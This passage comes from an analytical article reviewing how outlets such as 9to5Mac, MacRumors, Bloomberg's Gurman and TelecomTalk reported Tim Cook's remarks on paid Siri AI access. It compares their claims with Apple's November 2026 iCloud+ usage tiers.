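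English headlines had the same problem. A few hours after the call, Digital Trends published *Apple’s Siri AI is free, until you actually start using it* (Agarwal, 2026). The summary under the headline says only that heavy users "might eventually need a bigger iCloud+ plan". The headline is wrong under Apple's published terms, because timers, texts and other everyday requests never count toward a limit. It exaggerates less if the leaked limit of 20 server trips a day is correct.

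Some outlets preserved the uncertainty in Cook's remarks. India's Free Press Journal, in *Apple May Charge For Advanced Siri & AI Features In Future*, advised readers to treat the details as speculation until Apple made a formal announcement. KNTS (2026) wrote in iGeeksBlog's *Apple may make heavy AI users pay through iCloud+* that Cook had confirmed "the route Apple is considering, not the final bill". He also thought Apple was more likely to bundle higher limits with iCloud+ than to sell a separate Siri subscription, and the November tiers matched that prediction.

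### The add-on theory

MacRumors suggested on the day of the call that Apple might sell iCloud+ add-ons just for AI. PhoneArena and van Genabith repeated the idea, and Techlicious left it open. India's Tech2 referred to Apple's "Plus or Pro tier Siri AI plans", although Cook hadn't mentioned any such plans.

Ben Lovejoy made the fullest case that Cook's remarks pointed to an add-on, at 9to5Mac on 3 August. He wrote that people had until then assumed limits would rise with the size of the plan, from 50 GB to 200 GB to 2 TB, so many subscribers would get heavier use of Siri AI as part of a plan they already had. Lovejoy thought Cook's reply to Ng seemed to suggest that an iCloud+ subscription might not raise the limits by itself, and would only let customers buy an add-on that did.

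Lovejoy suspected bad news because Cook had been vague. He would have expected Cook to be clearer if higher limits simply came with iCloud+.

Lovejoy cautioned that Cook's language "may not mean that" and that Apple might still be deciding. He also thought an add-on might not affect most Apple users, because nobody yet knew where the limits would be or how much people would use Siri AI. But he noted that most people who find AI chatbots useful for more than occasional tasks end up paying for one.

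The November tiers don't include an add-on. The arrangement Lovejoy had begun to doubt was almost exactly right, except that the 50 GB plan adds nothing. AppleInsider's *Siri AI daily usage limits and fees will launch with iOS 27.3* (2026) still called it "fees", but a customer who already pays for 200 GB pays no new fee.

However, the tiers can't show what Apple was considering in July. Its public statements about paid access in September and early November would fit either an add-on or a bigger plan, so Lovejoy's fallback, that Apple hadn't made up its mind, is still plausible.

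The inference from Cook's vagueness was weak, since an executive without a complete plan would probably sound vague either way. Cook's answer to Mohan, about moving up a plan, was better evidence, but Lovejoy and MacRumors quoted only his answer to Ng. Luis A., KNTS and Cho drew on both answers and expected iCloud+ plans to include more AI use. Cho added that Apple might later sell packs of extra use or a separate AI subscription. Free Press Journal also expected tiers without using the answer to Mohan, relying only on the phrase "buy up the stack".

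Lovejoy warned in a headline that heavy use could cost more than people expected, and for some people it will, even without an add-on. A 2 TB subscriber who needs more use has to move to the 6 TB plan and pay for storage they may not want. An add-on might have been cheaper for that person, but it would have been worse for subscribers whose existing plan now includes enough extra use.

IT之家's *库克称苹果正评估算力成本，Siri AI额度方案尚未完善* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina, turned Lovejoy's opinion piece into news about Cook. According to its headline, Cook says that Apple is evaluating computing costs and that its plan for Siri AI quotas is incomplete. Cook had said the first but hadn't mentioned quotas. Further down, the report attributes Lovejoy's suspicion about an add-on to "some views", which makes one writer's guess look like an opinion that several people shared.

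### Gurman's 2 TB claim and the record of his forecasts

Gurman correctly said that 2 TB plans have higher limits, but he left out the 200 GB plan, which allows up to twice the standard limit. The 2 TB plan allows up to five times the standard limit. Someone who thought 2 TB was the smallest plan with higher limits and upgraded from 200 GB would spend another $84 a year, even if they needed only twice the standard limit.

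Readers could easily make this mistake because 2 TB was the minimum for the AI camera features. Apple's promise of more access with "most" iCloud+ plans was consistent with a minimum of either 2 TB or 200 GB, since three of the five plans offer at least 2 TB and four offer at least 200 GB. In June, MacRumors had guessed that every plan except the cheapest would qualify, along with Apple One, Apple's subscription bundle. For the storage plans, that guess was more useful than Gurman's later statement.

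Gurman's broader forecasts were right about the limits but have so far been wrong about a separate subscription. The table compares his forecasts with Apple's published plans as of early December 2026.

| Gurman's forecast | What Apple had announced |
|---|---|
| An "Apple Intelligence+" subscription with extra features (2024) | No separate AI subscription |
| AI that people would pay for in 2027 at best (2024) | Paid tiers in testing, starting with iOS 27.3 |
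| Older Siri features stay free and unlimited (June 2026) | Everyday requests don't count toward the limits |
| Tools that search personal data on the device stay unlimited (June 2026) | Unclear, since some requests that use personal data count as advanced |
| Limits on conversational and generative features (June 2026) | Daily limits on Siri AI and image tools |
| The same features later require a subscription (June 2026) | Free users keep a daily allowance |

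The closest match for the last forecast is AFM Cloud Pro in the Shortcuts app, which free users can't use at all. Gurman gave no date for that step, so it could still happen. He also expected the iCloud+ limits to lead to a standalone tier, but Apple has instead built more of its AI pricing into iCloud+.

### TelecomTalk's comparison with other phone makers

India's TelecomTalk (2026) wrote that Apple might charge separately for AI features, "which no other smartphone company is currently doing." This was wrong. Google, which makes the Pixel phones, had been selling a paid version of its Gemini assistant since February 2024. PhoneArena had reported in June that Google already kept its best Gemini features on the Pixel 10 Pro for paying customers.

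In its report on the July call, PhoneArena named Samsung as well as Google, because phones from both offer a limited free tier of Gemini and paid tiers. Google is the clearer counterexample, since Gemini is its own product. Cho also compared Apple's idea to Google's practice of selling Gemini with Drive storage.

The word "separately" was also a mistake. TelecomTalk contradicted it a few paragraphs later, saying that millions of people who already pay for iCloud storage would probably get the new Siri subscription at no extra cost. That is roughly what happened for subscribers with 200 GB or more, in the countries where Apple offers the extra use.

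### Whether Cook reversed his 2024 position

Cook told Wired what Apple had discussed up to 2024 but promised nothing about the future, so his July remarks didn't break a promise. His comparison of AI with multitouch did suggest a broader position, that AI was part of the device and the buyer had already paid for it. Apple has moved away from that position for heavy users.

The comparison to multitouch fits AI that runs on the phone better than AI that runs on servers, because on-device AI, like multitouch, costs Apple almost nothing after the sale. Christoffel's argument that hardware sales pay for free AI has the same limitation, because the price of a phone can cover only a limited amount of server use.

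Basic use is still free. Cook didn't promise this in July, but Apple's November support page, as quoted by Hackett, says that Siri AI and Apple Intelligence features are "available for free" on supported devices, with limits on some of them. The free offering is not quite the same as before. Image Playground, which Apple released in 2024, now has a daily limit for free users, but it is also more capable and relies on a server model.

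Romero doesn't object to paying, but she complained in PhoneArena that Apple was only now mentioning a charge. It had advertised its AI since 2024 as a reason to buy a newer iPhone. The June announcement weakens that complaint, at least for the weeks before the call. But Romero also wanted Apple to tell customers, before they upgraded their phones, where free use would end. Apple hadn't done so when it released Siri AI in September.
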